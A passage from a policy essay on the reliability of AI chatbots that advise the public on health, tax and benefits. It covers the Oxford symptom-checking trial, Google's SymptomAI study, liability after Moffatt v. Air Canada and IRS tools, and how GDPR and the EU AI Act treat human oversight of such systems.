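Choosing among the suggestions was hard because most of them were wrong. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, compared with the 34% expected from picking among the chatbot's suggestions at random. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) calls this a "two-way communication breakdown".

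Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked. A participant with the gallstones case never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which might have pointed to gallstones.

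*Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, published by the Singaporean news outlet CNA, reports that about half of the mistakes appeared to be user error. This claim goes further than the count of 16 supports, because some of the 30 conversations went well and the chatbots also made many mistakes. Two chatbots started with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones when the user gave more detail. Another focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the case. In one conversation, a chatbot recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line to someone playing a patient in Britain.

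Some users handled the chatbot well. When Llama 3 misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, one participant corrected it and reached the right conclusion. Another deliberately held back a symptom and used it to test what the chatbot suggested. This check needs no outside source, but it works only if the user can tell which symptom would be a good test. Others relied on the chatbot's tone, and one explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

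### Two descriptions of one headache

One of the ten cases was a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache on a Friday night at the cinema. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a potentially fatal bleed around the brain. Two participants described this case to GPT-4o in similar words. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but Bean and colleagues note that only one said the headache had come on suddenly. The chatbot told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

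The participant who got the right advice had written "worst headache ever", while the other had written "terrible", according to a Reuters report published as Newsmax's *Study* (2026). Apparently only the first participant mentioned that the headache began suddenly. Emergency doctors will almost certainly ask whether a headache is the worst of the patient's life and whether it began suddenly, according to Inside Medicine's *field notes two questions about headaches*, by a physician who has diagnosed many brain bleeds. The NHS tells people to call 999 for a sudden, extremely painful headache that does not go away.

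Two conversations can't prove that the missing detail caused the difference, because a language model may answer the same message differently each time. Testing this would require sending both messages many times. The omission also doesn't fully excuse the chatbot's answer, since a stiff neck and sensitivity to light are also on the NHS's list of symptoms.

Still, the pair shows why appropriateness is so hard for a user to check. Lying down in a dark room is sensible advice for a migraine, and a participant who doubted it and looked up migraine would probably have found a reputable page with the same advice. To correct it, they would have needed a page about brain haemorrhage, and the answer gave them no reason to open one. Only the student knows that his headache began in an instant, and he may not realise that this matters.

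A source link therefore works best when the answer is about the right subject but gets a detail wrong. If the answer is about the wrong subject, the link leads the reader further from the right one. This may be partly why people without a chatbot named more relevant conditions. A search on symptoms usually brings up descriptions of several possible illnesses, and the searcher can recognise her own among them. This is speculation, because the trial did not record what the people without a chatbot read.

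### Whether the chatbot should ask the questions

A doctor asks whether a headache was sudden rather than waiting for the patient to mention it. If a chatbot also asked such questions, it might recover much of what users leave out.

People seem willing to answer a chatbot's questions. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, built a Google chatbot that asks about the user's situation, and tested versions of it with people who had health questions of their own. In the first round, eight of ten participants preferred a version that asked questions for at least four turns before answering. In the second round, the chatbot put its questions among long answers, and only one of ten participants answered them directly. Some had not noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. The designers then moved the answer into a separate column, so only the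 questions appeared in the main conversation.

In the final round, 130 people each used this version and an ordinary Gemini model. The new chatbot asked a specific question in its first reply almost 90% of the time, compared with 8% for the ordinary one. People found the new one more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference about which to use in future. The experiment measured satisfaction and did not check whether the answers were right. Sayres and colleagues also cite research in which simply instructing models to ask clarifying questions made them perform worse.

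A much larger Google study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), did measure accuracy. From June 2025 to April 2026, it randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to discuss their real symptoms with one of five chatbots, all built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One chatbot let the user lead the conversation, two asked the standard questions that medical schools teach, and two chose their own questions. Each chatbot ended with a list of possible diagnoses, and the researchers counted the list as accurate if its top five included the diagnosis that the participant reported getting from a health professional.

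All four chatbots that drew out more information beat the one that relied on users to volunteer it, by an average of 27.57%. The two that asked standard questions were accurate 77.5% of the time and the two that chose their own questions 72.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. The standard questions' performance is encouraging for governments, because officials can check a fixed list for gaps before launch. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a chatbot that takes this approach further by following 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. It took the right path through them 99.1% of the time, but the conversations were simulated, so the figure doesn't account for people who misunderstand a question.

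A chatbot's questions can get users to give details they would otherwise leave out, but may do little to help them act on its answer. Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, but did not test whether people picked the right one or went to the right place for care. Participants in Oxford struggled to choose among two or three suggestions, and a list of five might be harder still. A chatbot that asks good questions and then gives one clear instruction, such as "call 999 now", could help with both problems, but neither Google study tested whether people would follow such an instruction.

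### Participants who were acting

People in the Oxford trial weren't ill and were working from made-up scenarios. Ethan Goh, who leads a group at Stanford University that evaluates medical AI, told CNA that people may talk to a chatbot differently about such scenarios than about their own health. A real patient can feel where the pain is, has a strong reason to get the answer right, and can answer follow-up questions that the written case doesn't cover. But participants had a description of every relevant symptom, while a real patient has to notice and remember them, possibly while frightened and in pain. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

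The Fitbit study answers part of this objection. Its participants had real symptoms, and the chatbot that let them lead the conversation still did worst. Evidently, people describing their own symptoms also leave things out, as people acting out a scenario do.

Its overall results are more favourable to chatbots than Oxford's. The right diagnosis was in the chatbot's top five for 77.7% of the participants who reported one, and for 72.6% of a separate group of 1,509 people from the general public. Doctors who read the same transcripts and wrote their own lists included it significantly less often. But these figures are more comparable to Oxford's 66% to 73%, the share of conversations in which a relevant condition came up, than to the 34.5% of answers in which users named one. They also depend on the 1,228 participants, fewer than one in ten, who reported a professional's diagnosis. The comparison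 with doctors is somewhat unfair because the doctors could not ask questions, as Breda and Sunshine (2026) acknowledge in *SymptomAI*, a shorter account on Google's research site.

Little research has tested what real patients do after such a conversation. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a randomised study with Included Health, an American healthcare company. The study would fill much of this gap if it records where people went for care and whether that was the right place.

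### Models from before 2025

All three models tested in the Oxford trial are now old. OpenAI told CNA that it has retired its model from the trial and that, according to internal data, its newer models answer health questions significantly better. Bean and colleagues accept that newer or specialised models will probably score higher on medical tests, but they doubt that people will necessarily make better decisions as a result.

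Outside tests of newer models give mixed results. *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, in the American trade publication Fierce Healthcare, covers a study at the hospital group Mass General Brigham. The most recent models did better than older ones but were still weak at listing the possible diagnoses. The researchers had switched off web search and step-by-step reasoning, which probably held the models back. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* reports on 16 versions of ChatGPT that each judged where to seek care in 45 cases, ten times per case. The best was right 78% of the time, and newer versions did no better overall.

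In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o chose the right level of urgency in 42.0% of 112 responses and GPT-5 in 45.5%, a difference well within the range of chance. Both recognised all 28 of the most urgent cases. When they were wrong, they tended to overestimate urgency, which is usually safer than underestimating it, the mistake people made in the Oxford trial.

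These tests all used models without people, so they can't settle the question. The Oxford team checked how well such tests predict what happens with real users. They gave the models 236 questions from medical licensing exams on the same conditions, and in several instances a model scored over 80% on a subject where fewer than 20% of its users got the case right. They also had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time, much better than real people. Real people and simulated patients mostly found different cases hard.

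A new model could help people more without scoring better on exams, and a much higher score might not make it more helpful. For example, it could help more by asking how a headache began or by making its main point clear instead of listing it with four alternatives. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the full Oxford design with current models. According to Newsmax, the team plans a similar study in other countries and languages, and over time. If they run it now, the comparison group will be different, because search engines rarely showed AI-written summaries in 2024 and many people who look up symptoms today will read one, even if they didn't mean to.

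### Whether the result carries over to benefits and tax

Benefits and tax are easier to ask about than illness in some ways and harder in others. Benefit rules are written down, so a service can in principle list every fact the answer depends on and ask for each one, which no doctor could do for a headache. Income and date of birth are also easier to report accurately than pain. If a fixed set of questions worked about as well as free questioning for symptoms, it should work at least as well for a benefit scheme with eight eligibility conditions.

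But a patient who gets the wrong advice may get worse and call for help, while a carer who wrongly concludes that she doesn't qualify for an allowance gets no such warning and may never ask again. People also have some idea of which symptoms are alarming, but few would guess that employer-provided health insurance could make them lose their childcare support, as it could for the parent on the tax authority's forum. People may therefore leave out relevant details at least as often in questions about benefits as in medical ones, and these omissions probably come to light later.

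There is little direct evidence. The tests described earlier, of models on referrals to social services, used simulated people, a method that gave misleading results in the Oxford trial. GOV.UK Chat's pilots used real people, but the published results cover answer accuracy and user satisfaction, not whether people went on to claim the right thing.

The Oxford design would transfer easily to benefits chatbots. Welfare advisers could write descriptions of ten households, including savings, a partner's wages and a few irrelevant details, and agree on what each household should claim. Half the participants would use the official chatbot and half the ordinary website, and the advisers would score what each participant decided to do. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, or less than £3,000 for all 1,298.

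## Who bears the loss when a user relies on a wrong answer

A person who follows a chatbot's wrong answer about tax or benefits may lose hundreds or thousands of pounds. Whether they can recover any of it from the body that runs the chatbot depends on liability, the legal duty to compensate someone for a loss. Liability also affects oversight, because only that body can correct the system, and it has less reason to look for errors if it never pays for them.

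Suppose a chatbot's errors cost users £600,000 a year, and the department that runs it could halve that loss by spending £200,000. The work would save users £300,000, so it is worth doing, but the department's accounts would show only the £200,000 cost. If the department had to compensate users in full, the same work would leave it £100,000 better off.

Departments have reasons to act on wrong answers even when users bear the loss. The Government Digital Service made GOV.UK Chat much more accurate, although the chatbot's terms make users responsible for checking its answers. Bad press also helped to close New York's chatbot, though this took almost two years.

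### The airline that had to pay

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong answer. It came from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, Canada.

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died in Ontario, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and later a flight back, and applied for a partial refund on 17 November. The airline refused, because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

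The chatbot's answer included a link to the page with the correct policy. When Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chat, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link.

Moffatt, who had no lawyer, won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements.

| What Moffatt had to prove | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed a duty of care | It did, as a company dealing with a customer |
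| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot contradicted the airline's own policy page |
| Air Canada made the statement negligently | It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on it | Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare |

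Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right information on the policy page. Rivers said the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

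That reply matters for government chatbots because governments usually advise users to open the source and compare it with the answer. Moffatt won despite having a link to the right page and apparently not using it.

The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. (The decision contains two addition errors of C$10 each, so the damages should apparently have been C$670.88.)

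The ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, has limited weight elsewhere. In a message to fellow academic lawyers, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Business Law Today also notes that it is not a court decision, but argues that companies should take it as a reminder that they are responsible for their AI tools.

The decision also leaves open what effect a good disclaimer would have had. It mentions no warning on the chatbot, and Air Canada claimed that its contract terms protected it but never produced them. The duty of care also rested on a commercial relationship, and a government that answers tax questions for free is not selling anything. Nor is a tax official free to change a tax set by the legislature, whereas an airline can choose to honour a discount it advertised by mistake.

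### Simplified answers from American agencies

In *Automated Agencies*, law professors Blank and Osofsky (2023) studied the tools that US federal agencies use to explain the law to the public. They tested the tools' answers and interviewed the officials responsible. They did the research for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent federal agency that recommends improvements to administrative procedure.

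The tools Blank and Osofsky examined most closely did not use generative AI. Emma, the immigration service's virtual assistant, matched a typed question to text that officials had already approved. The Interactive Tax Assistant, run by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), asks a series of fixed questions and then gives an answer. Both tools answered simple questions correctly, but their answers to harder ones showed what Blank and Osofsky call "simplexity", the presentation of complex law as though it were simple without changing the law itself.

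Blank and Osofsky asked Emma whether permanent residents could leave the United States for eight months. Emma replied that trips of less than a year usually do not affect permanent resident status. This was accurate, but an eight-month absence can interrupt the continuous residence required for citizenship. A lawyer would probably have asked whether the traveller planned to apply. Emma's answer dealt only with permanent residence, so it could have misled someone planning to apply for citizenship.

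The officials were confident in their tools. One said that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate", because the agency had vetted all of it. Some believed that users did not really rely on the answers, and all agreed that users could not rely on them in law. Blank and Osofsky argue that people do rely on the government's explanation, and that it is in practice binding on them because most cannot afford a lawyer to read the statutes.

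A taxpayer with money can get an answer she is entitled to rely on. *Exceptional Cases* (Cauble, 2025) describes the IRS's letter rulings. To request one, a taxpayer pays a fee, sets out all her facts and explains how she thinks the law applies. If the IRS agrees and she has disclosed everything relevant, she can generally hold the IRS to the ruling. Someone who uses the free tool has no such protection, and no way to tell the IRS about a fact the tool did not ask for.

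### One taxpayer's tax, interest and penalty

Cauble discusses an example from a later book by Blank and Osofsky. A recent graduate in her first job at a large company wants to know whether she can deduct the cost of an MBA on her taxes. In the Interactive Tax Assistant, she must say whether the expenses relate to a business or employment "already established" when the studies began. She answers yes because she has already started work, but the phrase has a technical legal meaning that may not cover her.

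The tool's answer gives the impression that she can deduct the cost. A sentence further down adds that employees can no longer deduct educational expenses under the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act. That sentence overrides everything above it, and Cauble considers its placement "a recipe for misleading taxpayers".

Suppose she misses the sentence, enrols, deducts $20,000 and pays tax at 22%. Two years later the IRS audits her return and finds the mistake. With simple interest at 7% and a penalty of 20%, both assumed for illustration, she faces a bill of $5,896 in three parts:

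- **Tax: $4,400.** She owes this whatever the tool told her. She would have owed it anyway, so in one sense she has lost nothing, but she may have enrolled only because she expected the deduction. Her reliance on the tool does not entitle her to one.
- **Interest: $616.** Cauble includes interest in what an audited taxpayer owes. It is easier to justify than a penalty, because she had the use of $4,400 for two years, though she never knowingly borrowed it.
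- **Penalty: $880.** Her reliance on the tool might help her avoid this part.

She has two possible defences against the penalty. One is that she had a "reasonable basis" for the deduction, but Blank and Osofsky say this must come from an official list of legal authorities, and the IRS's tool is not on it. The other is that she acted with "reasonable cause" and in good faith. This defence depends on the facts, and Cauble thinks her use of the tool may count in her favour without settling the matter. A court rejected it from a lawyer who claimed to have relied on the instructions for a tax form, but a recent graduate with no legal training might do better.

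People who get a wrong answer from an IRS employee have clearer routes to relief. The agency's manual allows it to waive penalties for people who relied on wrong oral advice. For wrong written advice, Cauble explains in *Disclaimers* that the law requires the agency to cancel the penalty if the taxpayer asked a specific question in writing, gave adequate and accurate information and relied on the reply. The tool carries a disclaimer that its answers do not count as this kind of written advice. Although the graduate's exchange with the tool was in writing, she may have less protection than if she had telephoned the IRS.

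If the IRS never audits her, she keeps the $4,400 and the Treasury bears the loss. But the IRS audits some groups more often than others. Cauble cites an estimate that it audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. For the 2017 tax year, it audited 1% of returns that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-paid workers, and 0.3% of other returns. People in these groups are therefore more likely than other taxpayers to bear the loss from a wrong answer themselves.

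A wrong answer can also make someone pay too much tax. Cauble gives Blank and Osofsky's example of a student with a swimming scholarship. The tool tells her that the scholarship is taxable, which may be wrong, and she pays. If she discovers the mistake after the deadline for amending her return, she can't use the tool's answer to get more time. Penalty relief wouldn't help her either, because she has no penalty to waive.

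### What ACUS recommended and what users believe

In June 2022 ACUS adopted twenty recommendations, based on Blank and Osofsky's research, in *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022). ACUS advises agencies to let users obtain a dated written record of their conversation. It also asks agencies to consider whether a person who relied on a tool in good faith should have a defence against penalties, and to announce their position prominently. It advises agencies that believe they can depart from their tool's answers to tell users so, including in the written record.

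Blank and Osofsky wanted agencies to grant the defence, but ACUS only asked them to "consider" it, which is weaker. ACUS's recommendations are also not binding, and an agency could fully follow this part by considering the defence and then telling the public that it does not exist.

The IRS has made some progress on records. Blank and Osofsky write that its tool offered no downloadable record until ACUS adopted the recommendation. The agency has been less clear about users' legal position. The disclaimer on its answers cites "section 6404(f) of the Internal Revenue Code", which few taxpayers will recognise as a rule about penalties. A separate IRS tool for the Earned Income Tax Credit is much clearer, with a statement that the agency "accepts no liability" for use of its estimate.

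Many people assume they have more protection than they do. Cauble (2026), in *Non-Experts’ Impressions of Informal Tax Guidance*, surveyed 2,191 American adults, who each read a story about a taxpayer, along with IRS guidance from a publication, the online tool or an imagined telephone call. Across the twelve groups, 29% to 95% of people interpreted the guidance in a way that was, or might have been, contrary to the law. In every group, more than half of those people were very or extremely confident in their interpretation.

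Cauble then asked participants what would happen to a taxpayer whom the guidance had misled. In two invented cases where the tool's answer was too generous, 36% and 49% expected the taxpayer to escape penalties. In two others where the answer was too harsh, 56% and 48% thought she would get more time to amend her return. Those who expected no penalties may sometimes be right, because a "reasonable cause" defence can succeed, but those who expected more time are wrong. Because the cases were invented, the survey doesn't show how many real taxpayers act on these beliefs.

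A clearer disclaimer would correct some of this, but it could also make the guidance seem pointless. One participant who noticed the existing disclaimer asked, "If they're not responsible for the advice they provide what's the point?" Cauble answers that guidance may still help people overall to reach correct conclusions about the law, even if they can't hold the agency to it. That seems right for filing deadlines, though Cauble doubts it for questions that depend heavily on individual circumstances.

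### Britain, where a warning may defeat the claim

A GOV.UK Chat user who gets a wrong answer about tax is in a similar position to the American graduate. She still owes the tax and, according to Which?, may face a penalty if she misses a deadline or pays the wrong amount. HMRC, the tax authority, may have to honour its incorrect advice, but only if relying on it was reasonable and enforcing the law would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. HMRC looks at whether the advice was clear and unconditional, whether it directly influenced what the taxpayer did, and whether she would end up worse off.

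The false statement that Tax-Free Childcare has no upper income limit would meet much of this test. Suppose a parent believes it, goes £50 over the limit and loses £2,000 of support, when a small pension contribution would have kept her below it. The statement was clear and unconditional, it led her to do nothing about the £50, and she is worse off. (HMRC might object that the chatbot belongs to the Government Digital Service and did not speak for the tax authority.)

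A user who relied on a wrong answer would probably fail to show that her reliance was reasonable. Which? thinks a user is unlikely to overturn a fine or penalty by pointing to an AI error, because the app repeatedly tells users to double-check and gives them links. In *Moffatt*, a link to the correct page did not make reliance unreasonable. The British service also gives explicit warnings, which could lead to the opposite result, though a court might still ask whether the government can promise reliable answers and then blame people for believing them.

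Experiments suggest that general warnings do little to help people recognise wrong answers. If Which? is right, the same warnings could still stop a user from recovering her loss. A deployer would then have a legal reason to keep a warning that barely protects users, and less reason to correct the system's errors.

She would also need proof of what the chatbot told her. The app keeps conversations for 90 days, so a landlord who asks a question in June and files his tax return in January will no longer have the chat. The service keeps its logs for longer but stores them separately from users' identities, which may make it hard to find his conversation. He would be wise to take a screenshot, as Moffatt did.

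Suppliers may also refuse responsibility. UK lawyers writing on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, describe a chatbot that advises carers of seriously ill relatives and appears to be in use across central and local government. In its privacy notice, the supplier disclaims responsibility for the advice. If the council that bought the chatbot does the same, a carer who misses out on a benefit may have nobody to claim against.

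### Canada, where the agency can waive penalties and interest

Canadian law also keeps the tax due, but it expressly allows the Canada Revenue Agency to waive interest and penalties. Rotfleisch, in *Why taxpayers cannot rely on advice from the CRA*, describes a truck driver whom the agency reassessed for 2011 and 2012 after he followed its incorrect information. According to Mondaq's *Taxpayer reassessed for acting on information given to him by the CRA*, the Tax Court dismissed his appeal because the dispute concerned what the law required, and the court had no power to grant relief from that.

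The same article explains that taxpayers can apply to the agency for relief from penalties and interest. The agency's policy expressly covers errors in its public materials and in information it has given to a taxpayer. A wrong answer from its chatbot would seem to fit one of these categories. But relief is discretionary, and the user would have to know she could apply.

She can also complain, though this may not get her any money. According to Western Standard, a Canadian news outlet, the agency told Parliament that taxpayers misled by its call centres could use the complaint process under the Taxpayer Bill of Rights. That document promises "complete, accurate, clear and timely information", but courts have held that it has no legal force. The Taxpayers' Ombudsman's *Back to Basics* describes another route, in which the ombudsman examines problems that affect many taxpayers and recommends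 improvements to the agency's service. Such an examination could lead the agency to correct a chatbot's error for everyone, even if the person who complained never recovers her loss.

### Waiving the penalty without changing the tax

The main objection to letting users rely on a chatbot is that its mistakes should not change the law. Legislatures set taxes, and two neighbours with the same income should owe the same amount even if one got a wrong answer. Generative AI strengthens the objection, because a user could rephrase her question until she got the answer she wanted and save only that conversation.

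Blank and Osofsky largely accept this. They would bind an agency to a tool's statement only if the tool gives every user the same statement and it does not conflict with formal law. That would help where the law is unsettled, but it would not give the graduate her deduction. They would not bind agencies to answers that depend on what the user typed, partly because users could manipulate those answers. For example, someone could enter the price of equipment, ignore the rule that it must be for a business, and obtain a statement that the cost is deductible.

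Cauble doubts that the IRS tool belongs in the second group. Its questions and possible replies are all fixed, so the IRS can foresee every answer. Users also have more reason to trust the result because it looks personal. Cauble contrasts this with generative AI, whose answers an agency cannot predict. That unpredictability is a good reason not to let the answers bind the tax authority. But the deployer chose to release the system despite it, so it seems fair for the deployer to bear some of the loss when an answer is wrong.

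Waiving a penalty does not change the tax owed. A penalty mostly punishes or deters carelessness, and someone who followed an answer from the tax authority's own tool has hardly been careless. Blank and Osofsky would therefore allow the defence for both kinds of answer if the reliance was reasonable. They think this condition, and the rules that require some taxpayers to disclose their source, would deter most abuse. The graduate would still owe the $4,400 in tax but not the $880 penalty.

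This defence would be of little use without a saved transcript. An IRS official can work out afterwards what a tool with fixed questions would have told a taxpayer, if the agency has kept the old version. A generative chatbot may answer the same question differently the next day, so the transcript may be the only proof of what it said. A complete, dated record would also show whether the taxpayer left out an important fact or asked repeatedly to get a "yes".

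Penalty relief does not help everyone. The swimmer needs more time to amend her return, which would let her recover only tax she never owed. The parent whose income went £50 over the childcare limit needs compensation for her loss, and paying it would leave the limit unchanged. The tribunal in *Moffatt* measured compensation in a similar way, by trying to put the customer where he would have been without the false statement.

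Compensation might be affordable. If the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot gave about 66,000 wrong answers in the 2026 filing season, and one in a hundred caused a provable loss of C$500, compensation would total about C$330,000. The rate and size of the losses are invented, and a few large claims could greatly increase the total. A deployer that had to pay might make its chatbot refuse more questions, including some it would have answered correctly.

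Compensation would also give users a reason to report errors. Claimants would submit the transcript and state how much they had lost, so the deployer would learn which mistakes cost people the most, though only among the mistakes that users had noticed.

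## What the law requires when AI informs the public but decides nothing

Compensation comes after someone has lost money, but a law can also require human oversight before anyone relies on an AI system's answer. Britain, the European Union and the United States have such laws for some uses of AI. Data protection law requires oversight when software makes a decision about a person. The EU's AI Act requires it when AI is used for certain purposes, such as assessing people for benefits. American medical-device law depends partly on who reads the output, and is stricter about software for patients than about software for doctors who can check its reasoning.

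A government chatbot that explains tax or benefits usually falls outside all of them.

### Decisions that software takes alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Exceptions include decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide for London councils by LOTI and Shoosmiths, lists the rights that come with such decisions: to obtain human intervention, to express a view and to contest the result.

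Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now generally let software make significant decisions alone, with tighter limits where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let them challenge it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes this as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

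These safeguards apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Under the ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), meaningful involvement requires someone to review the case before the decision takes effect, consider the relevant facts, and have the authority to change the outcome. The reviewer must also have suitable training in the system's limits and risks. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions would still have no human involvement. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and Recruitment*, expects the final version later this year, so details may change.

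Suppose a woman cares for her father for 35 hours a week and has a part-time job. Her pay is slightly above the earnings limit for a carer's benefit, but the rules deduct part of her pension contributions from her earnings. She applies, and software assesses her claim with no human involved, fails to deduct the contributions and rejects the claim. She has a right to know about the decision, to object, and to have a person review it.

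Suppose she asks a chatbot before applying. It overlooks the pension and tells her she earns too much, so she never applies. She loses the same money, but she has no decision to contest and no official has her file.

Her lawyer could argue that the chatbot's answer was itself a decision. The ICO's draft defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion reached after analysis that may "impact or influence actions taken", among other things. The chatbot analysed her pay, and its conclusion kept her from a benefit. But she is still legally entitled to claim it. Article 22C covers only decisions "taken by or on behalf of a controller", the organisation responsible for the data, and the department would reply that she took this decision herself. It could add that the chatbot only applied an earnings limit set by people, which the ICO generally does not count as a decision by the software.

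In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly, holding that a credit score can count as one if a lender draws strongly on it. But in that case the lender acted on the software's output, whereas the carer acted on it herself, so extending the ruling to her would be a considerable step. The argument for doing so would be even weaker if she had only asked what the earnings limit was, without giving any details about herself, because Article 22C requires a decision based at least partly on personal data.

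If a department's software does take decisions, British law would almost certainly not let the department name the claimant as the human involved. She lacks the training and authority that the ICO describes, and the ICO says that a decision can still be solely automated when a human only enters the data. Article 22C also gives her a right to human intervention "on the part of the controller", so the person who steps in must come from the organisation.

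LOTI and Shoosmiths note that, outside these articles, data protection law and public-sector rules often require human review and transparency. But the GDPR's accuracy principle covers data about the carer, such as her recorded income, not a chatbot's statement of the benefit rules. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that, even where the decision rules apply, organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

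### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, and a system can be high-risk even if it only provides information. Under Article 14, automation bias is a particular concern for systems "used to provide information or recommendations" to people who then decide.

A system is usually high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its intended purpose, or because it is part of a regulated product listed under Annex I. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use "to evaluate the eligibility of natural persons for essential public assistance benefits and services", as well as emergency call systems and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". For legal information, the nearest entry covers AI that helps judicial authorities research and interpret the law, so a chatbot that explains tenancy law to tenants is not on the list.

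Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop the system. Under the Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign this work to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Public bodies must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use, and this assessment must cover the oversight measures, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *Obligations on deployers*.

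None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The July amendments postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

### Whether a citizen could be the assigned overseer

A ministry that runs a benefits tool is its deployer. The Act's definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, excludes anyone using AI in "a personal non-professional activity", so a citizen who uses the tool is not a deployer and has no oversight duties. The ministry must assign oversight to "natural persons", but Article 26 does not say that they have to be staff. A ministry might therefore state in its terms of use that each user is responsible for overseeing the answers she receives.

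A ministry that treated the user as the overseer would have trouble meeting Article 26's requirements for competence, training and authority. The ministry doesn't know who is using the system, so it can't say whether she is competent. Her only training would be a few introductory messages like GOV.UK Chat's. She has the authority to ignore an answer about herself, but not to stop the system when it misleads other people. Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when they are subject to a high-risk system that helps make decisions about them, which suggests that the drafters thought of these people and the overseers as different groups.

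The ministry's best argument is that Article 14 requires overseers to have these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". That wording might excuse an overseer who cannot work the stop button, but it would hardly excuse one who doesn't know the rules. An end user can be an additional check on a high-risk system, but it is very hard to read the Act as letting her be the assigned overseer.

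Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that European and British law pays too little attention to the different ways in which people can be involved. These range from "trivial monitoring", where a person can only accept or reject the output, like a driver offered a single route, to "involved interaction", where person and machine pass the work back and forth. They favour involved interaction because it gives people more chances to notice problems. A chat with a benefits bot would often count as involved interaction, but more turns help only if the person or the bot knows what to ask. Otherwise, the carer could exchange twenty messages with it and never learn that her pension matters.

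### Three tools under the AI Act

| Tool | Likely status | Human oversight under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| General benefits chatbot that explains the rules | Not high-risk | No assigned overseer, but users must know they are dealing with AI |
| Eligibility assessor that tells a person whether she qualifies | Probably high-risk, but open to argument | Assigned and trained overseers from 2 December 2027 |
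| Emergency triage tool that tells a person where to seek care | Probably high-risk | The same, or from 2 August 2028 if it is high-risk only as a medical device |

The main duty for the general chatbot is in Article 50. Providers must design systems that interact with people so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Article 50 doesn't require the chatbot to be accurate or to offer contact with a human, so the carer could know she was talking to a machine and still lose her benefit.

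A disclaimer would not necessarily keep a chatbot in the category of systems that only inform the public. The EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by what its provider writes in promotional material. The British government's publicity for GOV.UK Chat invited people to ask whether they would get Pension Credit. If an EU ministry did the same, that publicity would be evidence that the ministry intended the chatbot to evaluate eligibility.

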